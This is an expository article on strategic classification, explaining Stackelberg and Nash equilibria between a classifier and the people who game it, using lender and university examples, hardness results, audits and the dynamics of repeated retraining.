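# Stackelberg equilibria in strategic classification, and how learning dynamics decide which outcome is reached

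## The game between a classifier and the people it classifies

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects can change their features to get a better result. Some loan applicants open extra credit cards because they have learned that this raises the score a bank gives them. Students applying to a university retake tests or switch to easier classes to improve their grades, and spammers reword their messages to get past an email filter. Designers usually fit such a classifier to data from people who were not yet responding to it, and the patterns in those data weaken once people do respond. This effect is commonly called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

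Researchers model strategic classification as a game between a decision-maker, who deploys a classifier or scoring rule, and agents, the people it classifies. Agents can change their features, but doing so takes effort or money. The same analysis applies to dishonest agents, such as spammers, and honest ones, such as an applicant who improves their credit history before asking for a loan.

### One score and one cutoff

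Suppose a lender sees one score for each applicant, and scores are initially uniform between 0 and 1. Applicants who start at 0.5 or above are qualified, meaning they would repay, and the rest are not. Raising a score costs the applicant 5 per unit and doesn't change whether they would repay. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, so nobody raises their score by more than 0.2.

If applicants could not move at all, a cutoff of 0.5 would be perfect. They can, so everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 rises to exactly 0.5, and the lender wrongly accepts 20% of all applicants. Now let the lender announce a cutoff of 0.7. Applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 climb to 0.7, those below 0.5 find the climb too expensive, and the lender makes no errors. (Somebody at exactly 0.5 would pay 1 to gain 1 and is indifferent, but a single point carries no weight in a uniform population.)

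This accuracy requires some qualified applicants to spend on raising their scores. Under the cutoff of 0.5, qualified applicants spend nothing. Under 0.7, those who start between 0.5 and 0.7 spend anything from almost nothing to almost 1, and 0.5 each on average. The total spent is the same under both cutoffs, because in each case a fifth of the applicants move and spend 0.5 on average. The higher cutoff shifts this spending from unqualified applicants, who use it to get acceptances they should not have, to qualified applicants, whom the lender would have accepted without it if nobody gamed their scores.

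A player's best response is the best action for that player given the other player's action. If the cutoff is 0.7, an applicant at 0.6 does best to move up by exactly 0.1, and an applicant at 0.4 does best to stay at 0.4. The lender is the leader, the player who commits to an action first, and the applicants are the follower, who sees that action and best-responds. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will best-respond, and the follower's response to it. If the lender cares only about errors, the equilibrium is the cutoff of 0.7 and the applicants' best responses to it.

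Besides moving first, the lender has to keep its cutoff at 0.7 after applicants respond, even though it then looks stricter than the data require. Nobody is left between 0.5 and 0.7, so a cutoff of 0.6 would sort the current applicants just as well. But if the lender lowered the cutoff to 0.6 and the next applicants knew it, those between 0.4 and 0.5 would move up enough to pass, and 10% of decisions would be wrong.

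Game theorists more often use the Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The cutoff of 0.5 and the applicants' response to it are not a Nash equilibrium, because the unqualified applicants all sit at exactly 0.5 and the lender would gain by raising the cutoff slightly. The cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.65 each form a Nash equilibrium with the applicants' response, but 0.65 leaves errors. With that cutoff, everyone between 0.45 and 0.65 moves to 0.65, and a quarter of them are unqualified, so the lender is wrong about 5% of all applicants. A lender who takes the applicants' positions as given has no reason to change the cutoff, because rejecting everyone at 0.65 would mean being wrong about 15%, and lowering the cutoff would correct no errors. The same holds for every cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7. A lender who anticipates how applicants will respond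 can remove all the errors by raising the cutoff to 0.7.

### The general form

Real classifiers have many parameters, and people can change many features. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, write the game in a form that covers these cases. The decision-maker picks a model $\theta$. The agents, taken together, pick a shift $\mu$, which summarises how they have changed their features. The decision-maker then sees data that follow a distribution $P(\mu)$, each data point $z$ consisting of somebody's features and true label. Each side has a loss, averaged over those data:

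$$L(\mu,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P(\mu)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad R(\mu,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P(\mu)}\,r(z;\theta).$$

Here $\ell$ is the decision-maker's loss on one data point and $r$ is the agents'. For the lender, $L$ is the share of wrong decisions, and $R$ is what applicants spend on their scores minus what acceptance is worth to them. The agents' best response to a model is

$$\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta)=\arg\min_{\mu} R(\mu,\theta),$$

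and the deployed loss is the decision-maker's loss after the agents have made it:

$$L(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta),\,\theta).$$

The model that minimises deployed loss is the decision-maker's strategy in the Stackelberg equilibrium. To choose it, the decision-maker accounts for how $\mu$ would respond to each $\theta$. In a Nash equilibrium, $\mu$ is also the best response to $\theta$, but $\theta$ minimises $L(\mu,\theta)$ with $\mu$ held fixed.

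Zrnic and colleagues call deployed loss Stackelberg risk. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call it performative risk and define it for any setting where deploying a model changes the data. One of their examples is a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely. They show that strategic classification is a special case. Each person drawn from the original population has features $x$ and label $y$, and responds to a model $\theta$ by choosing the new features $x'$ that maximise the benefit $u(x',\theta)$ minus the cost $c(x',x)$. The resulting data pair $x'$ with the old label $y$. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the model with the lowest performative risk.

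Recording the old label assumes that people's true labels stay the same when they change their features. This is reasonable for an applicant who opens credit cards only to look creditworthy, but not for one who pays off debts and becomes a safer borrower. If some of the people between 0.3 and 0.5 in the lender's example improved in that way, the figure of 20% would overstate the lender's errors.

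Deployed loss can differ greatly from the loss measured on existing data. Suppose the lender has been using a cutoff of 0.5 and tests other cutoffs on its records of how applicants under that cutoff turned out.

| Cutoff under test | Errors on data collected under a cutoff of 0.5 | Errors once applicants respond to the new cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.51 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 10% |
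| 0.70 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 30% | 10% |

On the records, a cutoff of 0.51 looks nearly perfect because it excludes the cluster of unqualified applicants at 0.5, while 0.7 looks no better than the cutoff already in use. After deployment the ranking reverses. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) split deployed loss into two parts that correspond to this table: the new model's loss on current data, and the change in that loss when the data move in response. They call reducing the first part "learning" and moving the data to reduce loss "steering". The 0.51 cutoff looks successful only because of learning, since its loss is 1% on current data but rises by 18 points when applicants move. The 0.7 cutoff has a 20% loss on current data and succeeds entirely by steering, which lowers that loss by 20 points.

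This literature uses other terms for the distinction between Stackelberg and Nash equilibria. A model is stable if retraining, which means refitting on the data the last model produced, leaves it unchanged. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches stable models to Nash equilibria and the models with the lowest deployed loss to Stackelberg equilibria. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the deployed loss of the best commitment is never higher than that of a stable model, since the leader is free to commit to the stable model. The size of the gap depends on the problem, and for the lender it ranges from zero at a cutoff of 0.7 to 10% of decisions at 0.6.

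### Where the model came from

The German economist von Stackelberg introduced the idea of a leader who commits in *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, a book on competing firms first published in 1934. In the standard textbook version, two firms with no production costs produce quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the same good, which sells at a price of $a-q_1-q_2$. The follower's best response to $q_1$ is $(a-q_1)/2$, so the leader maximizes its profit by producing $a/2$. The follower then produces $a/4$, and the leader earns $a^2/8$, twice the follower's $a^2/16$. If the firms chose simultaneously, each would produce $a/3$ and earn $a^2/9$. The leader's commitment has to be binding because, once the follower has settled on $a/4$, the leader would earn more by cutting back to $3a/8$, and a follower who expected the cut would have produced more.

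The economist Eric Maskin credits the model with anticipating subgame perfect equilibrium, a later refinement of Nash's concept. This refinement requires the follower's plan to be optimal after every move the leader could make, including moves the leader never makes, which rules out empty threats. The lender relies on the same property when predicting how applicants would react to a cutoff that nobody has tried.

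Machine learning researchers came to the subject through spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) set up a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter malicious messages but leaves innocent ones alone. The adversary alters a message only when the benefit of getting it through exceeds the cost of the changes, which is the same calculation the loan applicant makes. They defined Nash equilibrium for the game but left its general form as an open question, partly because the number of possible strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features and partly because they doubted that real opponents play optimally. They instead studied one move by each side. Starting with a filter trained without an adversary in mind, they worked out the spammer's best reply and then the best new filter against that reply.

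*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) makes the learner a Stackelberg leader. Brückner and Scheffer had earlier studied Nash equilibria for the same problem. Here they give three conditions under which a filter designer can safely play a Nash equilibrium: the spammer must also play it, there must be only one, and the spammer must know nothing about the filter before writing. The last condition fails whenever spammers can send test messages and see which get through. The paper therefore assumes that the spammer sees the filter and responds by minimising his own loss, and it chooses the filter that minimises the learner's loss given that response.

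Brückner and Scheffer tested the approach on four collections of email, training on older messages and testing on later ones in date order. Counting only test periods with a statistically significant difference, their best Stackelberg filter beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5 times, and it beat a filter built on the Nash equilibrium 16 times and lost 14 times. The experiments are therefore good evidence for taking the spammer into account, but little evidence on whether leading beats Nash play on such data. On the collection that covered the shortest period, most methods did about equally well, probably because the spam had hardly changed in that time, as Brückner and Scheffer suggest.

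Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) introduced the name "strategic classification" in *Strategic Classification*, which moved the setting from spammers to people seeking a school place or a job. It opens with the example of the number of books in a household, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If an admissions office used this number, parents would soon buy books just to raise it. In the game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant sees it and may alter the input at a known cost. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly. The classifier outputs $-1$ or $+1$, so changing a rejection to an acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, who alters the input only if the cost is below 2 and leaves it unchanged if both options are equally good.

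This work differs from the research on spam in two ways. Hardt and colleagues reject zero-sum models, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because a good student's admission to a good college benefits both the student and the college. They also define the equilibrium over the whole population, whereas Brückner and Scheffer defined it over the training sample. Hardt and colleagues therefore had to prove that a classifier learned from a sample would perform well on new people. Their motive was partly political. Credit scorers and others often justify secrecy as protection against gaming, but information about a classifier leaks, and regulators sometimes demand disclosure. Secrecy would be unnecessary if a classifier stayed accurate even when everyone knew how it worked.

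The assumption of full disclosure has persisted. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) still describe the standard model as one in which the classifier is revealed and agents best-respond to it perfectly, before relaxing that model.

### From an equilibrium to a deployed system

A Stackelberg equilibrium specifies what a decision-maker should commit to, but not how one who does not know $\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}$ would find that commitment. Banks and platforms mostly refit their models on recent data or adjust them a little at a time, and the people they classify are learning too. The outcome depends on the learning procedure. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a very broad class of learning algorithms converges to stability, the Nash-like outcome, which need not be the best commitment.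 The class includes every online algorithm whose average loss on the data it meets approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Zrnic and colleagues point out that the order of play is not fixed in advance either, since a decision-maker who updates faster than the agents can end up as the follower. Someone about to deploy a classifier therefore has to ask which outcome their update method will reach, and how much worse it is than the best commitment.

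## Computing the equilibrium when the agents' response is known

A decision-maker who knows how agents will respond can compute the best commitment before deploying anything, and the loss from that commitment is the benchmark for every learning procedure. The decision-maker must know what agents want, which moves they can make, how they break ties, and whether a move changes their true label or only their observed features, since each of these can change the equilibrium.

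### What agents want and how far they can go

The lender's applicants only want to pass a cutoff, so none of them climbs beyond it. Agents who want the highest possible score behave differently, because every increase is worth something to them. Suppose a university predicts how well students will do, $y$, from a test result $x$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and if nobody games the test it predicts perfectly, so $y=x$. The university publishes a score $\theta x$ with no constant term. Each unit of score is worth 1 to a student, and raising the test result by $d$ costs $cd^2/2$. A student who starts at $x$ picks the $x'$ that maximises

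$$\theta x'-\tfrac{c}{2}(x'-x)^2, \qquad\text{which is}\qquad x'=x+\frac{\theta}{c}.$$

Every student inflates their result by $\theta/c$, wherever they start. If the university's loss is the squared error of its score, the deployed loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big(x-\theta(x+\theta/c)\big)^2=(1-\theta)^2+\frac{\theta^4}{c^2}.$$

The first term comes from giving the test too little weight, and the second from inflation, which grows with the weight. When $c=1$, a weight of $\theta=1$ has a loss of 1, no better than giving every student a score of 0. The equilibrium is $\theta\approx0.59$, with a loss of 0.29. (A university that could subtract a constant would remove the inflation entirely, since all students inflate by the same amount.)

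When agents only want acceptance, their response can be predicted without a full cost function. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) points out that an agent who values acceptance at 1 will consider exactly those points that cost less than 1 to reach, so a list of reachable points predicts the same behaviour. For the lender, a cost of 5 per unit is equivalent to a distance budget of 0.2. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) uses a manipulation graph, which has a node for every possible set of features and an arrow from $x$ to $x'$ if an agent at $x$ can move to $x'$. This suits separate steps such as taking out another credit card or changing jobs. But a list or a graph leaves out what each move costs, so it can predict the lender's errors but not what applicants spend. Neither works for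 the university's students, because how far they go depends on $\theta$.

### Ties, and moves that change the true label

In the game of Hardt and colleagues, indifferent agents stay put, whereas *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they move. This difference doesn't matter in a uniform population, but real scores are often round numbers. Suppose the lender's applicants only have scores in steps of 0.1. If indifferent applicants stay, every cutoff from 0.6 up to but not including 0.7 avoids errors. If they move, 0.6 no longer avoids errors but 0.7 does. A lender who picks 0.7 expecting them to move will reject every qualified applicant at 0.5 if they stay. A cutoff of 0.65 avoids errors in both cases.

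Whether a move changes the true label matters much more. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, express the difference through the loss. Let $f^*(x)$ be the true label of a person with features $x$, let $h$ be the classifier, and let $x'$ be the person's features after the move. The classifier errs when $h(x')\neq f^*(x)$ if the person is gaming, and when $h(x')\neq f^*(x')$ if the person improves.

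Attias and colleagues show that if raising a score does make the lender's applicants better borrowers, every cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 is free of errors. A cutoff of 0.5 turns everyone who started between 0.3 and 0.5 into a qualified borrower, so the lender accepts 70% of applicants. A cutoff of 0.7 accepts only 50%. A lender who mistakes improvement for gaming and sets the cutoff at 0.7 therefore makes no errors, but loses the fifth of all applicants who could have become good customers. If the lender instead mistakes gaming for improvement and sets the cutoff at 0.5, it misclassifies a fifth of all applicants.

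Shrivastava and colleagues study cases in between, where a higher score raises the probability of a good outcome without guaranteeing it. For a single feature, they prove that the best cutoff lies between the one that ignores responses and the one that treats every response as gaming. They also prove that, if a decision-maker cannot estimate how a higher score affects outcomes, the best classifier that treats every response as gaming is at least as accurate as the best classifier that ignores responses.

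The experiments give this advice mixed support. On US census income data, a standard classifier had an error rate of about 40.6% after people responded, compared with about 19.5% for one trained to expect gaming and about 6.4% for one trained to expect improvement. On law school data, however, the classifier trained to expect gaming had an error rate of about 30%, compared with about 5% for the standard one. The guarantee covers the best possible classifiers, and a trained one can do much worse. The experiments also used a model fitted to the original data to assign labels after people changed their features. This assumes, as the theory does, that someone who acquires new features has the same prospects as people who always had them. That is plausible for coursework but false for a parent who buys books only to improve a child's predicted success.

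In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) let each agent manipulate, improve or do nothing, and assume that improving costs more than manipulating but tends to raise the score further. A firm that anticipates these choices sets a stricter cutoff than one that doesn't, which leads more agents to improve, even though the firm cares only about its own returns.

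### Solving for the best commitment

With the response specified, finding the equilibrium is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\mu,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu\in\arg\min_{\mu'} R(\mu',\theta).$$

If the agents' inner problem has a formula for its solution, the decision-maker can substitute it into the outer problem and solve that as an ordinary optimization problem, as the university did with $x+\theta/c$. The lender can do the same. Under a cutoff $t$, it approves applicants who started at $t-0.2$ or above, so its error rate is $|t-0.7|$ for any $t$ between 0.2 and 1.

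Hardt and colleagues found a large family of costs for which this works with any number of features. They call a cost separable if an agent who moves from $x$ to $y$ pays

$$\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}.$$

Here $c_2(y)$ is the cost of being at $y$, and $c_1(x)$ is the amount subtracted because the agent starts at $x$. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Agents must also always be able to avoid any cost by not gaming.

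Let $v$ be the value of acceptance. An agent at $x$ gets in if there is an accepted point $y$ with $c_2(y)-c_1(x)<v$, so only the accepted point with the smallest $c_2$ matters. If that smallest value is $s$, the agents who get in are exactly those with $c_1(x)>s-v$. Any classifier therefore lets in the same agents as the rule that accepts every $y$ with $c_2(y)\geq s$. The decision-maker loses nothing by considering only rules of this kind, and so only has to search for the best value of $s$.

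That number is easy to find because the rule with price $s$ makes the same errors after deployment as a cutoff of $s-v$ on $c_1$ would make if nobody moved. The decision-maker can take $m$ labelled examples from before deployment, compute $c_1$ for each, try the $m+1$ cutoffs that divide them differently, and keep the one with the fewest errors. It then adds $v$ to that cutoff and publishes the result as a cutoff on $c_2$. If no point has exactly that price, it uses the highest available price below it. For the lender, both scales are 5 times the score and $v$ is 1. The best cutoff if nobody moved would be 2.5 on the cost scale, so the lender publishes a cutoff of 3.5, which is a score of 0.7.

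The number of examples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on how complicated the true labels are, because the best achievable classifier is only a cutoff on the cost scale. This is also a limitation, since the classifier weighs features by how much they cost to change rather than by how well they predict.

A small change to the cost function can remove this restriction. Suppose applicants have two independent features, both uniform between 0 and 1. They are qualified if the first is at least 0.5, and the second predicts nothing. Raising either costs 5 per unit, and acceptance is worth 1. Under the separable cost $5\max\{0,(y_1+y_2)-(x_1+x_2)\}$, an applicant can lower the second feature and raise the first by the same amount at no cost. The lender can then only use the sum of the two, and even the best cutoff is wrong about 25% of applicants. Shrivastava and colleagues instead use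 a cost function that counts each feature's increase separately and gives no credit for decreases. Agents then put all their effort into the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. A decision-maker can take any linear classifier with non-negative weights, raise its cutoff by the most that agents can add to their score, and recover its original decisions exactly. Here the lender would accept everyone whose first feature is at least 0.7 after they respond, and make no errors.

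*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises separable costs on related grounds. Under such costs, moving between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction, which is unrealistic. Hardt and colleagues extended their method to the minimum of $k$ separable costs, which can represent any cost on a finite population, but the running time grows like $m^k$. They also tested the basic method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, with deliberate errors in its assumed cost function. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little. The spammers' responses were simulated, so the test shows that the method tolerates a wrong cost function, but not that real spammers would respond this way.

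### When computing or learning the equilibrium is hard

For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the best classifier is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even if the decision-maker knows everybody's true label and costs behave like distances, so that a move costs the same in both directions and a detour never lowers the total cost. In the proof, acceptance is worth 2 and every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5, so agents only make the moves that cost 1.5, and these form the edges of a manipulation graph. Accepting one point lets in all its neighbours, good and bad, so the decision-maker has to find the best combination of overlapping neighbourhoods. The theorem concerns getting very close to the optimum, with a permitted error that shrinks as the population grows, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within,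 say, 1% of the best accuracy.

Local search is a common way around NP-hardness. The decision-maker starts with any classifier, changes the decision at one point if that lowers the deployed loss, and repeats until no single change helps. The search must stop, because each step lowers the loss and a finite population has finitely many classifiers, but it can take exponentially many steps. Polynomial local search (PLS) is the class of problems where the goal is to find a solution that no small change would improve, and the small changes can be checked quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that finding a classifier that no single change improves is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class. Unless every problem in PLS can be solved in polynomial time, no method can reliably find even a local optimum in polynomial time.

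Their proof starts from a hard problem about networks: split the nodes into two groups so that moving any single node would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Each link becomes a qualified applicant, and each node becomes an unqualified one whose features the applicants on its links can copy. Accepting a node is an error in itself, but it lets in the qualified applicants on its links. Suppose a link of weight $w$ stands for $2w$ qualified applicants, and each node stands for as many unqualified ones as the total weight of its links. If the decision-maker accepts one end of a link, it gains $2w-w=w$. If it accepts both ends, it gains $2w-2w=0$, because the second end lets in nobody new. The gain in correct decisions is then exactly the weight of the links between accepted and rejected nodes. (An extra group of unqualified applicants for each link stops the decision-maker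 from accepting the link's own features directly.)

These results concern populations and costs built to be difficult, and they assume the decision-maker already knows the true labels. Learning from a sample raises a different problem. A class of classifiers is learnable in the ordinary sense if its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, is finite. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) proved that a class with a VC dimension of 1, about as simple as a class can be, may become unlearnable once people on a line can move a fixed distance.

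In a simpler version of their construction, each set $S$ of whole numbers from 1 to $n$ has one classifier, which accepts only the points $i+x_S$ for $i$ in $S$, where $x_S$ is a small decimal whose digits encode $S$. For $S=\{1,3\}$, it accepts 1.101 and 3.101. No two classifiers accept a common point, so the VC dimension is 1. If people can move by up to 1/3, somebody at $i+1/3$ can reach an accepted point exactly when $i$ is in $S$, so after people respond, the classifiers label these $n$ people in every possible way. The full construction puts no limit on $n$, so the VC dimension after responses is infinite.

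Nobody would deploy such a classifier, and Filmus and colleagues also show that a learnable class remains learnable if both the classifiers and the possible moves can be described using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This condition covers linear rules, many decision trees and neural networks, and the usual distance costs. Cohen and colleagues had earlier shown that every learnable class stays learnable if each agent has at most $k$ possible moves, with a VC dimension that grows by a factor of about $\log k$. Their result is consistent with the example above, because a person who can move anywhere within 1/3 has infinitely many moves.

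Real improvement can make learning easier or harder. Attias and colleagues give an extreme case where everyone can reach every point. The decision-maker then needs only one qualified example. It accepts only that point, so everyone moves there and becomes qualified, even if the class has an infinite VC dimension. In their example of harder learning, the qualified people are those between 1/4 and 3/4 except at one unknown point, and everyone outside that range can move anywhere. No finite sample guarantees an expected error below 25%. This bound depends on their assumption that agents who can reach several accepted points move to an unqualified one if there is one. If a classifier mistakenly accepts the unqualified point, everyone outside the range moves there, even though nearly all the other accepted points are qualified.

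Sharma and Sun worked out which classes of classifiers a decision-maker can learn regardless of how people can improve, if it must choose a classifier from the class. The class must have finite VC dimension. In addition, for every sample with at least one unqualified person, the class must contain a classifier that fits the sample and accepts only points that every other fitting classifier in the class also accepts.

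### What the equilibrium costs qualified people

The lender's objective counts errors but not what applicants spend. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures that spending with the social burden, which is the average, over qualified people, of the least each would have to spend to be accepted. For a lender's cutoff $t$ between 0.5 and 1, the social burden is $5(t-0.5)^2$.

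| Cutoff | Errors | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 5% | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 10% | 0.45 |

Milli and colleagues prove that any cutoff more accurate than the one that ignores responses also has a higher burden. The equilibrium cutoff has the highest burden of any worth considering, since anything stricter is worse for both sides. Their theorem assumes that moving costs something only if it takes a person to features with a better chance of a good outcome. The lender's example breaks this assumption, because somebody at 0.5 is already certain to repay, but it follows the same pattern. In that example, the last gains in accuracy add the most burden: going from 20% errors to 10% adds 0.05, and going from 10% to none adds 0.15. Milli and colleagues therefore argue for a cutoff between the two extremes in many settings, and consider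 it an advantage of Nash equilibria that they include less burdensome cutoffs.

The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose raising a score costs one group of applicants 10 per unit instead of 5, perhaps because they have less money or less information. Members of this group can raise their scores by only 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.7 shuts out the fifth of their qualified members who start between 0.5 and 0.6. Milli and colleagues prove that raising the cutoff never narrows the gap in burden when one group has higher costs, and that it widens the gap when one group's qualified members start with lower scores. They found the second pattern in 301,536 US credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They assumed the cost of raising a score rather than measuring it.

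Randomizing decisions can reduce spending. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the game to rules that accept people with some probability. Suppose the lender rejects everyone below 0.4, accepts everyone above 0.6, and raises the probability of acceptance steadily from 0 to 1 in between. An extra 0.01 of score then raises the chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 and costs 0.05, so nobody gains by raising their score. The lender misclassifies 5% of applicants, as with a cutoff of 0.65, but nobody spends anything. However, 5% of qualified applicants are rejected by chance.

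### Audits as a second instrument

The analysis so far assumes that the decision-maker can respond to gaming only through the choice of classifier. But lenders can also verify incomes, and universities can check documents. Suppose the lender keeps its cutoff at 0.5 and detects half of all faked scores, with rejection as the only penalty. Faking now gives an applicant only a 50% chance of acceptance, so only applicants within 0.1 below the cutoff try it, and the lender catches half of them. Errors fall from 20% to 5%, and qualified applicants don't have to spend anything to be accepted.

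Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the decision-maker's side of the bilevel program. The decision-maker commits to a linear classifier, a probability $p_j$ of detecting a fake on each feature $j$, and a penalty. For an agent whose score is $g$ short of the cutoff, faking feature $j$ has a total price of

$$\frac{g\,c_j}{w_j}+p_j\Delta,$$

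where $c_j$ is the cost per unit of faking, $w_j$ is the feature's weight, and $\Delta$ is the difference to the agent between being accepted and being caught. The agent compares the cheapest fake with the cheapest honest way to pass.

In their example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake an income for 0.3, or fake an asset report for 0.2, and $\Delta$ is 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the total cost is 0.4 for the fake income and 0.3 for the fake asset report, so the applicant fakes the asset report. If it detects 40%, these costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. A rate of 20% would be enough, since it raises the total cost of faking the asset report to 0.6, the same as the credential. Without audits, the lender would have to give the asset report less weight or ignore it, even if it is informative about honest applicants. The calculation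 assumes that agents know the detection rates and that the chance of getting caught depends on which features they fake, not on how much they fake them.

Choosing where to audit is NP-hard when agents can fake overlapping sets of features and the number of audits is capped, but it becomes tractable if the decision-maker pays for each audit instead. Audits also accuse some honest people by mistake, so Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare is highest with just enough auditing to deter gaming. Agents respond only to the product $p_j\Delta$, so the same deterrence can come from more detection or harsher punishment. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few audits, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more audits.

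## Retraining on the data the classifier produces

When a deployed model starts making more mistakes, most decision-makers fit a new one to recent data. They deploy it, wait for people to respond, and then do the same again. In the notation of the game, the next model is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;L\big(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta_t),\,\theta\big).$$

Agents respond to the old model $\theta_t$, and the decision-maker then chooses the new model that does best on the resulting data. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. It is attractive because the decision-maker doesn't need to know what agents want or what it costs them to change their features.

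A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable model and the agents' response to it form a Nash equilibrium. Finding the Stackelberg equilibrium would require comparing models on the data each would produce, but retraining compares them only on the current data, so it is not guaranteed to stop at the best model to commit to.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. The decision-maker can check whether a model is stable by refitting just once on the data that model produced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that to show a model is optimal, the decision-maker has to compare it with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would produce.

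### The lender refits its cutoff

Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 0.50, the best one before anyone responds. After each round of applicants, it tries every multiple of 0.01 as a cutoff and keeps the old one if no other does better. Suppose also that it eventually learns whether each applicant was qualified, including those it rejected, although real lenders usually see repayment only from people they accept.

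| Cutoff in use | Errors after applicants respond | Best cutoff on those data | Errors of that cutoff on those data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0.51 | 1% |
| 0.51 | 19% | 0.52 | 2% |
| 0.55 | 15% | 0.56 | 6% |
| 0.59 | 11% | 0.60 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 0.60 | 10% |

A fifth of all applicants always gather exactly at the cutoff, so raising it by 0.01 rejects that whole group. At 0.50 they are all unqualified, so raising the cutoff looks very beneficial, but the next applicants move up another 0.01 and errors fall by only one percentage point. As the cutoff rises, the group at the cutoff includes more qualified people. At 0.60 half of the group is qualified, so rejecting it would create as many errors as it corrects, and raising the cutoff would also reject the qualified people just above it. The lender stops there after ten retrainings, with an error rate of 10%.

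If the cutoff starts at 0.65, which is already a Nash equilibrium, it never moves and errors stay at 5%. If it starts at 0.80, applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 cannot reach it, so the lender sees that it has rejected qualified people. The lender lowers the cutoff to 0.50, which would sort the current data perfectly. The next applicants game the new cutoff, and it climbs to 0.60 again.

None of these runs reaches 0.70, the cutoff at which the lender would make no errors. That cutoff is stable, but retraining ends there only if it starts there. A lender who starts at 0.71 falls to 0.50 and then ends at 0.60. Every start below 0.60 or above 0.70 ends at 0.60, the least accurate stable cutoff. A lender who starts between 0.60 and 0.70 stays at the starting cutoff.

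With steps of 0.001, the climb from 0.50 would take 100 retrainings instead of ten. The rule for breaking ties matters more. When the cutoff is 0.60, nobody is left between 0.40 and 0.60, so any cutoff in that range does equally well on the current data. A lender who always chose the lowest of these cutoffs would never settle.

The stable cutoffs also depend on every applicant being willing to game. If a tenth of applicants never change their scores, the best commitment is still 0.70, but it now has 2% errors because the lender rejects the honest applicants between 0.5 and 0.7. In the data collected under that cutoff, lowering it to 0.50 would accept those applicants without accepting anyone unqualified, so retraining moves the cutoff away from 0.70. Retraining moves it away from every other value too, so no cutoff is stable and the lender cycles. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic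 Classification* (2021) proves a general version of this for one-dimensional classifiers. Stable points exist if everybody games or if nobody does, but disappear for any mixture of the two. The stable cutoffs in the lender's example are therefore fragile, since few real populations consist entirely of people who game perfectly.

### The university refits its weight

The university's problem is smoother, because each student's response changes gradually with the weight $\theta$. If the last weight was $\theta_t$, every test result in the new data is too high by $\theta_t/c$. Fitting a new weight to those data gives

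$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{1}{1+\theta_t^2/c^2}.$$

With $c=1$ and a starting weight of 1, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73, 0.65 and so on. A high weight causes a lot of inflation, so the next fit gives the test less weight. Students then inflate less, and the following fit gives it more. The swings shrink, and the weight settles at about 0.68, with a deployed loss of 0.32. The Stackelberg equilibrium has a weight of 0.59 and a loss of 0.29.

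The reason for the gap applies well beyond this example. Because a weight of 0.68 minimizes the loss on the current data, cutting it slightly would barely change that loss, but it would lead the next students to inflate less. Retraining doesn't account for this effect because it treats their inflation as fixed, so the university relies too much on the test.

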